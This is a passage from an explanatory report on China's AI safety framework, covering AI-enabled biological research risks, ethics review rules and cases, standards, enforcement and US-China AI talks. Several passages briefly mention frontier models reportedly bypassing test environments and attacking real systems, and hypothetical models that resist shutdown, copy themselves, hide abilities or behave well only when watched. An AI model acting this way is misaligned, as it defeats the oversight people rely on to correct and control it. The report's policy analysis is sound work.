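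Some Western experts worry about states as well as terrorists. Bettelheim and Owens report on a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The specialists thought the main threat was AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. A poor country without a weapons programme could gain a good deal from AI, so the argument that governments already have experts doesn't apply to every government.

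A September 2026 disclosure by the American AI company Anthropic also suggests that the risk extends beyond terrorists and amateurs. Between December and August, the company disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of the cases involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The Straits Times describes work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and to adapt bird flu to mammals. Some of the researchers tried to evade safeguards or hide the purpose of their work.

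These people were researchers and evidently had some expertise. Their purpose is less clear, because such work can help with vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine. The company saw the cases as evidence that "significant dual-use research efforts are associated with state actors of concern", but concluded that they were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from its models.

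That phrase doesn't identify a country, and neither do the published descriptions of the two virus projects. Other parts of the same report don't justify inferring one. Anthropic also described a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, but The Straits Times presents this as a hacking case, and the group's language doesn't establish that a government directed it.

If Anthropic is right about state involvement, some of the usual checks become less useful. The company wants to verify users through signals from their accounts and institutions, which should help to distinguish amateurs from working scientists. But a state laboratory can supply a real address, real staff and a plausible research project. TC260's advice to trace the end use of AI systems is also hard to apply here, because the company would have to find out what happens inside a laboratory whose government may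 not want it to know.

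## Research ethics when AI enters biology

The warning about research ethics in version 2.0 applies even when nobody wants a weapon. A well-intentioned study can still injure a patient, expose a family's genetic data or change an embryo's genes. Ethics committees are supposed to stop such studies before they start.

### Wider access to biological information

Sheehan and Singer summarise the clause as saying that AI will bring new ethical risks to science "as biological information becomes more widely accessible". They seem to have combined this with a separate risk, emotional dependence on human-like AI, which their sentence presents as a second cause of the same problem. Jiang quotes the passage on emotional dependence separately, and it is about people who grow attached to AI products, not about researchers.

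That leaves one stated cause, access to information. A summary can't settle the exact wording, though, and "information" could mean two things here.

The more likely meaning is know-how. A model can explain to a computer scientist how to choose a target for gene editing, which used to require years of training or a colleague's help. Biology students learn much of their research ethics along with the techniques, because supervisors insist on consent forms and ethics committees send applications back. Someone who learns only the techniques from a chatbot may not know that these committees exist.

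A lack of laboratory skill or money is an obstacle to research, as it is to making weapons. Australian researchers quoted by Zaobao estimate that the equipment and materials for a biological weapon cost tens of thousands of dollars. AI will probably change who can plan a study long before it changes who can carry one out.

"Information" could also mean data about people, such as genome sequences. In that case the worry is privacy, and the person who misuses the data may be a trained geneticist.

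Two other mechanisms often come up in this discussion, but they are inferences and don't appear in the summary of the clause. The first is that research may move out of the institutions that review it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively lightweight model, trained further on detailed genomic data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria. A small company or a few friends could therefore carry out the design stage without a university's computing centre.

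The second is that it may be unclear who is responsible when a model proposes the experiment. Tools for this already exist. In February 2025 Google announced an AI system meant to help scientists "in creating novel hypotheses and research plans" (Whittle and Harrer, 2025, *AI can fuel research misconduct*). The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* presents an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no human clearly answers for the harm if an AI agent makes a mistake or invents data.

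Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University make a similar argument in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026). They write that after an AI system causes harm, the data suppliers, the developer, the platform, the deploying organisation and the user can pass the blame to one another. They recommend logs, audits and a rule that a human bears final responsibility in high-risk settings.

Chinese measures from September 2024 already make the investigator responsible for the scientific and ethical soundness of a clinical study, with no exception for ideas suggested by software. The gap is more practical than legal, because an investigator can sign for a design, and a committee can approve it, without understanding why the model selected it.

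It is unconfirmed whether version 3.0 keeps the clause, and the official release notice doesn't list individual changes. TC260 still writes in the introduction to the chapter on risks that AI affects "ethical norms" (伦理规范). This is consistent with keeping the clause but much too general to restate it.

### A separate warning about research skills

Version 2.0 also warns that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). SESEC summarises this as a threat to education and innovation. Geopolitechs traces the concern to version 1.0 and gives the example of students losing their creativity by relying on AI. But it also attributes to version 1.0 a class of derivative risks that wasn't in that version, so it probably confuses the two.

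The claim that AI weakens researchers' skills is independent of the claim that it erodes research ethics. A doctoral student who can't design an experiment without a chatbot may still follow every rule about consent and animal welfare.

The two warnings would also need different evidence. To test the one about skills, a researcher could ask students who are used to working with AI and students who aren't to design experiments without a chatbot, then compare the designs. That comparison wouldn't show whether either group respects patients.

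The two problems might combine in ethics review. According to the Hastings Center, the essay also warns that automating routine research tasks could weaken the training of future scientists. Some of those scientists will later sit on ethics committees. If they have never checked a gene-editing design by hand, they will have trouble spotting a bad one, whether a person or an AI produced it. For now this is only a plausible guess, and any effect would take many years to appear.

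### Why genetics stands out in China

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which produces a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls had no disease to treat, and any change in their reproductive cells could pass to their children.

Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The charge reflected a gap in Chinese law, which did not yet make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

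China filled several legal gaps in the following years. A State Council regulation on human genetic resources took effect in July 2019, although officials had begun work on it well before the scandal. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires anyone doing medical or research work on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law the same year made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

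The 2018 case did not involve AI, but it probably explains why Chinese drafters think of genetics when they need an example of a sensitive field. Officials remember it as a failure in which a capable scientist with private money worked around the review system.

Wu Heqi and Sun Yuanjun write in *基因信息应用中的伦理风险与治理路径* (2025) that genetic information can reveal hereditary diseases and might help someone make a weapon aimed at particular genes. They recall the public argument in China after Fudan University and other institutions published a reference map of Chinese genomes, covering 36 ethnic groups, in *Nature*. Some critics objected to publishing it at all.

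Wu and Sun also see more ordinary dangers, such as data leaks and discrimination against people whose genetic risks become known. China produces more genomic data than almost any other country, but they describe its storage as fragmented and its risk controls as weak. AI models for biology need large genomic datasets, so this background would explain the clause if it is about access to data.

### The rules for ethics review

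Geopolitechs lists ethics review among the governance measures in version 2.0, but TC260 doesn't run any ethics committees, so in practice the review relies on rules that other authorities wrote. Five sets of these rules matter for AI in biology.

| Rules | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for ethics review of life science and medical research involving humans | February 2023 | In force; issued by the National Health Commission and three other bodies |
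| Measures for science and technology ethics review (trial) | Issued September 2023 | In force on a trial basis; issued by ten bodies |
| Measures for investigator-initiated clinical research in medical institutions | September 2024 | In force; issued by three health authorities |
| Measures on ethics review for AI | April 2026 | In force; issued by MIIT and nine other institutions |
| Regulation on clinical research and clinical translation of new biomedical technologies | In force since 1 May 2026 | Administrative regulation of the State Council |

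The 2023 trial measures have the broadest scope. Ten bodies signed the notice dated 7 September 2023, including the science, education and industry ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. The measures require ethics review for research on people (including work with human samples or personal data), research on laboratory animals, and other projects that may raise ethical problems for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

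This last category is the important one for AI, because a model that designs a virus on a computer uses no patients or mice. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. A Chinese team that wanted to repeat this work would need ethics review only if someone decided that it might endanger health or the environment. Careful people could disagree about that, and the first to decide is usually the scientist who wants to do the work.

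The measures make each university, research institute, hospital or company responsible for the ethics review of its own work. An organisation that does ethically sensitive work must set up a review committee and give it staff, an office and money. Other organisations may set one up if they see a need.

A committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and its expertise must cover law and ethics as well as science. An organisation without a suitable committee must ask another organisation's committee in writing to review its research. The same applies to researchers without an employer, so the rules at least formally cover people who work alone.

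Certain projects also need a second opinion from a panel of at least five experts, which a ministry or local authority organises. The science ministry attached a list of seven kinds of research to the measures:

- the synthesis of new species with a major impact on human life, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into animals;
- basic research that changes the genetic material in the nucleus of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos;
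- clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and psychiatric diseases;
- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise or steer public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that are dangerous to safety or health.

The third entry covers laboratory versions of what He Jiankui did. The list doesn't include gene-editing treatments for living patients that leave reproductive cells unaltered, or the use of AI to design those treatments. The last entry would cover an AI system that decided a patient's dose by itself, but not a tool that suggests a design to a scientist, because such a tool isn't a highly autonomous decision system.

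The AI measures of April 2026 use the same two-stage method but are directed at work on AI. The developer of a protein-design model clearly has to consider them. It is less clear whether a hospital that only uses the finished model must do so, and the hospital could reasonably assume that the medical rules apply instead.

The newest and strongest text is a State Council regulation, 《生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例》. "Clinical translation" (临床转化) in the title means moving a treatment from research into ordinary medical use. The commentator Qi Zhi explains in China Science Daily that the regulation requires new techniques to have a scientific basis and forbids applications that harm health or violate ethical principles. It also uses a list to control which techniques may enter use.

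### An illustration: one gene-editing study in two settings

In a hypothetical study, a child has a rare liver disease caused by one wrong letter of DNA. An AI model proposes a base editor, a molecular tool that changes a single letter without cutting through both strands of the DNA, and a harmless virus to carry it into the liver. The people who want to test the treatment are a team at a large hospital in the first version of the study, and five people with a rented laboratory and money from the child's relatives in the second.

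| Stage | Hospital team | Private group |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs the editor | Review if the team uses the child's genome; otherwise a judgement call | Same duty, but nobody is watching |
| Animal tests | The hospital's committee reviews them | The group has to find an outside committee |
| First treatment | Scientific review, ethics review and the 2026 regulation | Few lawful routes without a hospital |
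| New warning after approval | The team has to report it | Nobody to report it to |

The hospital's committee has a reason to review the project while it still exists only on a computer, because the child's genome is human data. The committee reviews the project again before the animal tests and once more before treatment. A scientific review should also examine the study's hypothesis, methods and safety. The project wouldn't need review by a second panel under the list of seven, because the treatment doesn't involve embryos or reproductive cells.

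The committee could easily underestimate the risk that a design which passed the AI's safety check is unsafe. Suppose the model is used to screen 1,000 possible editors, of which 100 are safe, and its safety check is right 95% of the time for both safe and unsafe designs. It will pass 95 of the safe ones and 45 of the 900 unsafe ones, so almost a third of the designs that pass are unsafe. A committee that reads "95% accurate" in the application, and sees only the one design the team picked, would probably guess that the risk is about 5%.

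Laboratory tests should catch many of those 45, so the error need not reach a patient. But the committee would have to know to ask how many designs the model rejected and how the team checked the chosen design. None of this needs a new law, but the committee does need at least one member who understands such models.

The private group of five has the same legal duties, but there are far fewer chances for anyone to notice a breach. Ethics review in China, as elsewhere, begins when a researcher submits an application. If the group never applies, no committee has a record of them. They can download an open-weight model and do the whole design at home.

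Researchers become more visible once they need physical materials and facilities. A supplier may screen their DNA order, but it is checking for dangerous organisms and would have no reason to stop an order for a human liver gene. Animals also come from suppliers, and giving the treatment requires a doctor, a room and somebody who can manage a severe reaction. Any of these people might ask to see an ethics approval.

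They might also accept a forged one, as happened in 2018. After that, the law can punish the group for illegal medical practice, but usually only once a patient has been harmed or someone has disclosed the work. In this example, AI makes planning easier for both teams, but it helps the private group more because the hospital already had experts.

If the five people registered a company, they would have to set up an ethics committee for sensitive work or use another organization's. Their own committee would help only if its members were willing to reject their employer's proposals, and a company of five would struggle to find seven suitable members. The sensible solution would be to hire an established hospital's committee, which would put the study through the same kind of review the first team started with.

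### The death at Xinhua Hospital

A real case has tested the first of these settings. In 2026, *Science* and Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retracted papers, reported that a six-year-old girl had died after experimental base editing at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, which is part of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school. Qi Zhi compiled a timeline from public information in *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (齐, 2026), and China Science Daily printed a revised version a few days later.

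AI plays no part in Qi's account of what went wrong, so the case isn't evidence that AI has weakened research ethics. It is useful as a test of the review system that AI-designed treatments would also have to pass.

Doctors diagnosed the girl in 2023 with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a disorder of brain development linked to a mutation in the CHD3 gene. Her family contacted a team at the medical school's Songjiang institute and informally paid for research and treatment. The team designed a base editor for her mutation and planned to use a virus to carry it into the fluid around her brain and spinal cord.

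| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | The team submits a paper on its animal experiments to *Nature* |
| 2 January 2025 | The hospital's ethics committee approves the clinical study |
| 17 February 2025 | A toxicology report finds liver damage in all four macaques that received the same kind of delivery |
| Soon afterwards | The family completes the consent procedure |
| 24 March 2025 | The girl receives the treatment |
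| A week later | She dies of severe complications |
| Early 2026 | The animal paper appears without mentioning her treatment or death |

The committee approved the study 46 days before the toxicology report existed, so it can't have considered the results. All four monkeys had moderate to severe damage, and one on a high dose also had kidney damage. Four monkeys is a small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss, because a treatment that injured only half of all animals would injure all four about 6% of the time.

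There were still 35 days between the report and the injection. Qi rightly asks whether the committee had any way of following the study after approval, and whether the researchers asked for a second scientific and ethical review. The public timeline doesn't settle either question.

The rules allow a committee to suspend a study it has approved, and they require the head of a project to tell the committee about changes that could alter the ethical risk. But scheduled follow-up reviews can be up to 12 months apart. If this committee had waited a full year, it would have looked at the study again nine months after the girl's death. Until then, any suspension depended on reports from the people who most wanted the study to go ahead.

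The expected benefit was also doubtful. Ethics committees can accept a high risk if a patient will otherwise die soon. Qi argues that the girl's condition does not kill in the short term, so a potentially lethal treatment needed much stricter scrutiny. Scientists don't fully understand how a CHD3 mutation leads to the disorder, and better behaviour in edited mice doesn't establish that a child would benefit.

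The team's own paper supports this criticism. In the passage Qi quotes, the researchers acknowledged that mouse models could not adequately guide doses or use in humans, and called the gap between animal and clinical work a major challenge. They had treated the girl about a year before the paper was published.

The family was paying, which made independent judgement harder. Qi warns of a serious conflict of interest if researchers funded this way also provide the treatment, develop the technology and have a commercial stake in it. Desperate parents may take in only the hopeful part of an explanation. The measures on research involving humans require institutions to keep conflicts of interest from influencing ethics decisions, but Qi doubts that a hospital's ethics committee can easily restrain one of the hospital's leading scientists.

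Publicity added pressure too. The research was publicized as an autism breakthrough, although only about a third of the 237 known patients worldwide have autism or similar symptoms. The family later wrote to *Nature* asking for a retraction, according to the headline of an article linked in Qi's first version.

Qi calls for curbs on the "out-of-control behaviour" (失控行为) of a few "mad scientists". *Shikong* (失控), the term also used for loss of control over AI, here refers to people whose institutions have failed to stop them.

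The 2026 regulation was not yet in force. It might have helped, because it requires a scientific basis for a new technique and has more legal weight than the ministries' measures. But the hospital already had a duty to weigh risks against benefits, and a committee already had the legal power to refuse approval. The weak point was the period between approval and injection, and a new regulation helps there only if someone is required to review unfavorable findings as they arrive.

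In the 2018 case, He Jiankui avoided genuine review, whereas at Xinhua Hospital the child died even though review took place. A system that can fail in both ways will have trouble with AI-designed treatments, which could lead to more private attempts and more unfamiliar applications for committees to review.

### Evidence that AI has weakened research ethics

Direct evidence is limited. No case described here involves a scientist who skipped ethics review because an AI tool made it possible, or a committee that approved a harmful study because an AI had designed it. This isn't surprising, because someone who avoids review has reason to keep quiet, and a committee may never learn that a chatbot wrote half of an application.

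The best-documented biological case is a review article on sperm stem cells by three researchers in Xi'an, published in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* on 13 February 2024. It contained an AI-generated picture of a rat with an absurdly large and anatomically impossible penis, along with three nonsensical diagrams. *生成式 AI 的使用对科学论文质量造成严重损害，中国学者论文 3天被撤稿*, a case note on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website, describes how readers noticed and the journal withdrew the paper within three days.

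The researchers had disclosed using the image generator Midjourney, and the publisher allowed such tools. One reviewer later said that he had assessed only the science and that the decision about the pictures belonged to the publisher. This is a small but real example of blurred responsibility, since everyone involved could blame somebody else. But the case is much better evidence of sloppy publishing than of dangerous biology, because nobody got hurt, no ethics committee was involved, and a careless author could have drawn a bad diagram by hand.

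The five cases that Anthropic disclosed come closer to what the clause describes, because the users were working scientists. Zaobao reports that all were outside the United States and that the company banned their accounts. Some of them tried to hide their purpose from the company, but that doesn't mean they hid it from an ethics committee, and some may have had every approval their own institution required. Any who lacked approval might have done the same work without a chatbot.

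The July 2026 evaluation in Beijing makes it more plausible that AI enables untrained people to do research, but nobody has counted how many have tried.

The claims about a responsibility gap and a loss of research skills rest mostly on argument so far. Yang and colleagues also criticize the usual remedy, which is to attach an ethical check to every stage of an AI system's life. They warn that such checks can easily turn into reports, audit records and checklists that amount to compliance on paper. The Xinhua Hospital committee's approval may have been compliance of this kind, even though the committee had no AI to review.

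Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Committees could ask applicants whether a model proposed the hypothesis, the design or the safety assessment, then compare how often those studies and others have problems. Hospitals could also record how long a new safety result takes to reach the committee, which would be useful to know even if the comparison found no difference.

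## How much force the documents have

A company that ignores the Framework breaks no law. The advice can still matter if officials turn it into standards or informally hold companies to it. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called version 3.0 a ruler for regulators, also told 央视新闻 that customers will trust a company more if it follows the Framework. That incentive may work for privacy or fraud, which customers notice. It is much less likely to work for loss of human control, because customers cannot tell whether a model would resist a shutdown command.

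### From guidance to standards

Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which Sheehan and Singer describe as a map of the current and future standards that the Framework would need.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260 releases version 1.0 | Guidance |
| January 2025 | TC260 releases the draft standards system | Plan |
| By October 2025 | Standards for labelling AI-generated content take effect | In force |
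| September 2025 | TC260 invites organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks, ten days after version 2.0 | Invitation |
| July 2026 | A research centre led by the industry ministry starts work on a safety benchmark | Recruiting partners |
| September 2026 | Press reports that a mandatory standard on agent safety is in preparation | Drafting |

Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. They expect Chinese officials to turn their guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than American officials will.

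The labelling standards are the only finished items in the table, and they are weaker evidence of the Framework's force than they look. CAC rules had required labels on some kinds of synthetic content since January 2023, well before the Framework existed, so a labelling standard would probably have been written without it. A grading standard would be better evidence because it would come directly from version 2.0. But a year after the invitation, version 3.0 still left the detailed grading criteria to future national standards and industry rules, according to OhmyNews.

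The AI safety benchmark is the most practical of the newer steps. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre wants companies and experts to help build it. The centre considers current frameworks inadequate and wants a standard platform for testing whether companies comply. The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated attacks with human checks to find hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

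Neither loss of control nor biology appears in that description. "Value alignment" could include tests for models that deceive their evaluators, but this is less likely because the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's existing security requirements for generative AI services. The risks in those requirements include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and unreliable answers. If the research centre is reusing that list, its benchmark will have little to do with an AI system that copies itself or helps to design a virus.

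Adding an entry on loss of control wouldn't be enough if the benchmark produced one overall score. With 31 equally weighted risks, a model could fail one completely and still score 97%. A useful test of extreme risks would need a separate pass mark for each.

### The check before launch

The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. These rules don't cover a protein-design tool that one laboratory uses internally or an agent that a company tests on its own servers.

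The emphasis on public opinion is typical. Sheehan and Singer find that China has adopted binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. They don't expect this to change, but they see the attention to weapons and loss of human control as a serious attempt to prepare for large-scale risks.

Version 3.0 also still puts development first, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives opportunities more weight than risks "in both rhetoric and practice". This priority doesn't make the warnings empty, since a government can want more air travel and still ground an unsafe aircraft, but it does make enforcement the better test of how seriously China takes them.

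### Whether China has stopped a model

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of a Chinese authority delaying, refusing or withdrawing an AI model because of loss of control or biological risk. No Chinese developer appears to have announced that it was holding back a model for either reason.

The closest cases involve other problems. Moonshot itself decided to filter hacking-related material out of its training data because of cyber risk, and it still released the model. The Guangzhou Internet Court's order against agent software concerned access to another company's app.

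The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing process but no list of refusals, so a developer could have changed or dropped a model after a private conversation with officials. But the CAC does publicise its enforcement. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. It would have some reason to publicise action against a dangerous model too, if only to warn other developers. The lack of known cases is therefore modest evidence that nobody has yet used the Framework's most serious warnings to stop a product.

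Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments on frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models. An industry alliance published a set of safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, CAICT and several other institutions released an expanded version that added frontier risks and international cooperation, IT之家 reports. CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing. A company that breaks a commitment risks embarrassment only if someone publishes the test results.

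Immature testing is another obstacle to enforcement. CAICT acknowledges in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, that defences are still exploratory, evaluation is getting harder and traditional management methods fit AI poorly. Sheehan and Singer also thought in 2025 that China's evaluations of frontier risks lagged behind American ones. The CAC would find it hard to refuse a model for hiding its abilities if two laboratories couldn't agree on whether it had.

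### The general AI law

China has discussed a general AI law for years without passing one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. Scholars have published their own proposals. DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) contains an unofficial draft from a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project, and the Nanjing University proposal of April 2026 is a similar text. Legislators can borrow from these proposals, but neither has official status.

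An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. It calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, along with support for algorithms, training data and computing power. The article doesn't set a limit that a particular model could exceed.

In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin called for faster progress on specific laws for AI research, development, application and oversight, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call suggests that such laws were still unfinished and that a powerful ministry wants them. Laws on research and development would cover work that the filing rules do not, because those rules apply only once a service reaches the public.

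### Domestic and foreign readers

The force of the warnings depends partly on whom TC260 is writing for. If the Framework is mainly for diplomats, it may contain warnings that no Chinese regulator plans to act on. If it is mainly for domestic officials and companies, it is more likely to preview future rules.

Sheehan and Singer argue that version 2.0 is mainly domestic. TC260 released it at Cybersecurity Week, which they call "a thoroughly domestic event", although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. At the UN meetings, China instead presented an initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. They also cite the domestic standards that followed version 1.0. In their view, the Framework lets China lead by example abroad but isn't preparation for any particular treaty.

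There is also decent evidence that the documents have a diplomatic purpose. In the opening lines of version 1.0, TC260 wrote that it was implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI, and promoting consensus among governments and international organisations. The official English translations also suggest this purpose. Lin's article on version 2.0 in the state-run Science and Technology Daily had a headline about a guideline for "global collaboration", and Xinhua's notice on version 3.0 again links the project to the Initiative.

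The foreign ministry also uses the document. On 15 September 2026, a day after the release of version 3.0, spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when asked about American warnings on AI, ETV Bharat reports. His answer shows that the document is useful to diplomats, but not that TC260 wrote it for them. The release date is not evidence of that either, because version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington only because Cybersecurity Week took place then.

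Sheehan and Singer's view is more convincing for most of the text. A diplomat has little use for nine pages on agents' identities, permissions and retirement, but a software company could turn them into a checklist. The appendix on trustworthy AI, however, includes a right not to be forced to take sides, which is of little use to an engineer and is clearly meant for other governments. The same appendix lists human control as its first principle, so the warning about loss of control is probably meant for both companies and governments.

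### Statements from leaders and ministries

Xi gave the subject political weight in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where one of his four points was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控). Two months later, the release notice for version 3.0 gave the same words as the document's guiding principle. Officials were evidently following his lead, although the slogan leaves them free to decide what counts as controllable.

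A week after the speech, the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong discusses the Hugging Face intrusion at length and writes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that countries should speed up governance while they develop AI, and should certainly not refuse to develop it.

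The most direct official statement came from the CAC on 1 September 2026, when Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five challenges from AI at a press conference. Wang said that frontier models had recently bypassed test environments and attacked real systems, and that the risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控) required high vigilance. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carries the Chinese wording. Global Times' English version, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, leaves out the word "extreme".

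Wang also said that AI has lowered the barrier to entry in biology, genetics and other fields with high ethical risks, which could lead people to cross the bottom line of research ethics. This makes it more likely that the similar warning in version 2.0 is about people gaining know-how, and not mainly about the privacy of genetic data. It also shows that the regulator still held this concern two weeks before version 3.0 came out. But Wang listed this risk as one example of misuse, between harmful online content and falling demand for labour, and did not announce a measure against it.

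Chen Yixin set different priorities in a 13 September article in the CAC's own magazine. Chen lists six risks, with political security first, and neither AI escaping human control nor the erosion of research ethics in biology is among them. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls the article one of the clearest accounts of how China assesses AI, and says Chen views risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

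Chen's proposals are still relevant to loss of control. They include stronger security reviews and a supervision platform that would monitor AI risks and give early warnings. A platform built to catch foreign cyberattacks might also detect an agent that had escaped its test environment, because both produce unusual network traffic. It would be much less useful for finding a model that behaved well only while it was being watched.

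Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads Chen's article as a red line before the talks with Washington. In World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, which draws on The New York Times, Gao argues that Beijing treats AI safety as an adversarial matter and won't trade data sovereignty or political security for an international agreement. This is a fair reading of Chen, whose job is to look for threats, but it fits Guo less well. Two days after Chen's article, Guo called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

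Chinese official media are suspicious of American advice on safety. Zhong blames the July intrusion on a market-first American policy that pays too little attention to safety, and also criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was outpacing its safeguards and called for coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, a plan that left China out. ETV Bharat linked to a report headlined "Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development". A competitor's call to slow down is easy to dismiss when it includes restrictions on China.

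Distrust extends to test results. Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of using false reports on AI models to smear others' technology. Some foreign evaluations may well be unfair, but a regulator that suspects a smear will find it harder to act on a real warning from a foreign laboratory.

### Talks with the United States

In Washington in late September 2026, Xi and US president Donald Trump set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

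Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean it is specifically about machines that surpass humans. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese text contains nearly the same commitments but calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Neither text commits anyone to delaying a model, sharing test results or accepting inspections. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to a country that was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

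The plans became somewhat more specific in November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could help Chinese regulators, who are short of reliable tests. It would also require each country to reveal some of what its evaluators look for, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up.

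Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI "always" under human control. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency's summary, as Rediff quotes it, has only the general wording about human control. It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place.

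The incident channel could be the most useful result if both governments use it. A direct line between officials would be faster than OpenAI's email to a public mailbox in Australia, but the company would still have to inform its own government first. Neither government has published a deadline for doing so or a definition of which incidents are serious enough to report.

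## Chinese and Western accounts of catastrophic risk compared

A channel for reporting AI incidents works only if the officials at both ends recognise the same events as incidents. Chinese and Western texts already describe most of the dangers involved, so it is possible to check how far they agree. The comparison has to be between documents of the same kind. The Framework is a catalogue of risks with advice for developers, so contrasting its calm tone with an American chief executive's warning about extinction reveals little about what either side asks developers to do.

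### Who wrote the Western texts and whom they bind

The European Union's nearest equivalent is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts, and the drafting took nine months, according to a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but they do so to meet compulsory duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

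The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) is binding. It took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is not much for a company of that size. OhmyNews notes that, without a single federal rule, state laws like this one and companies' own policies fill the gap.

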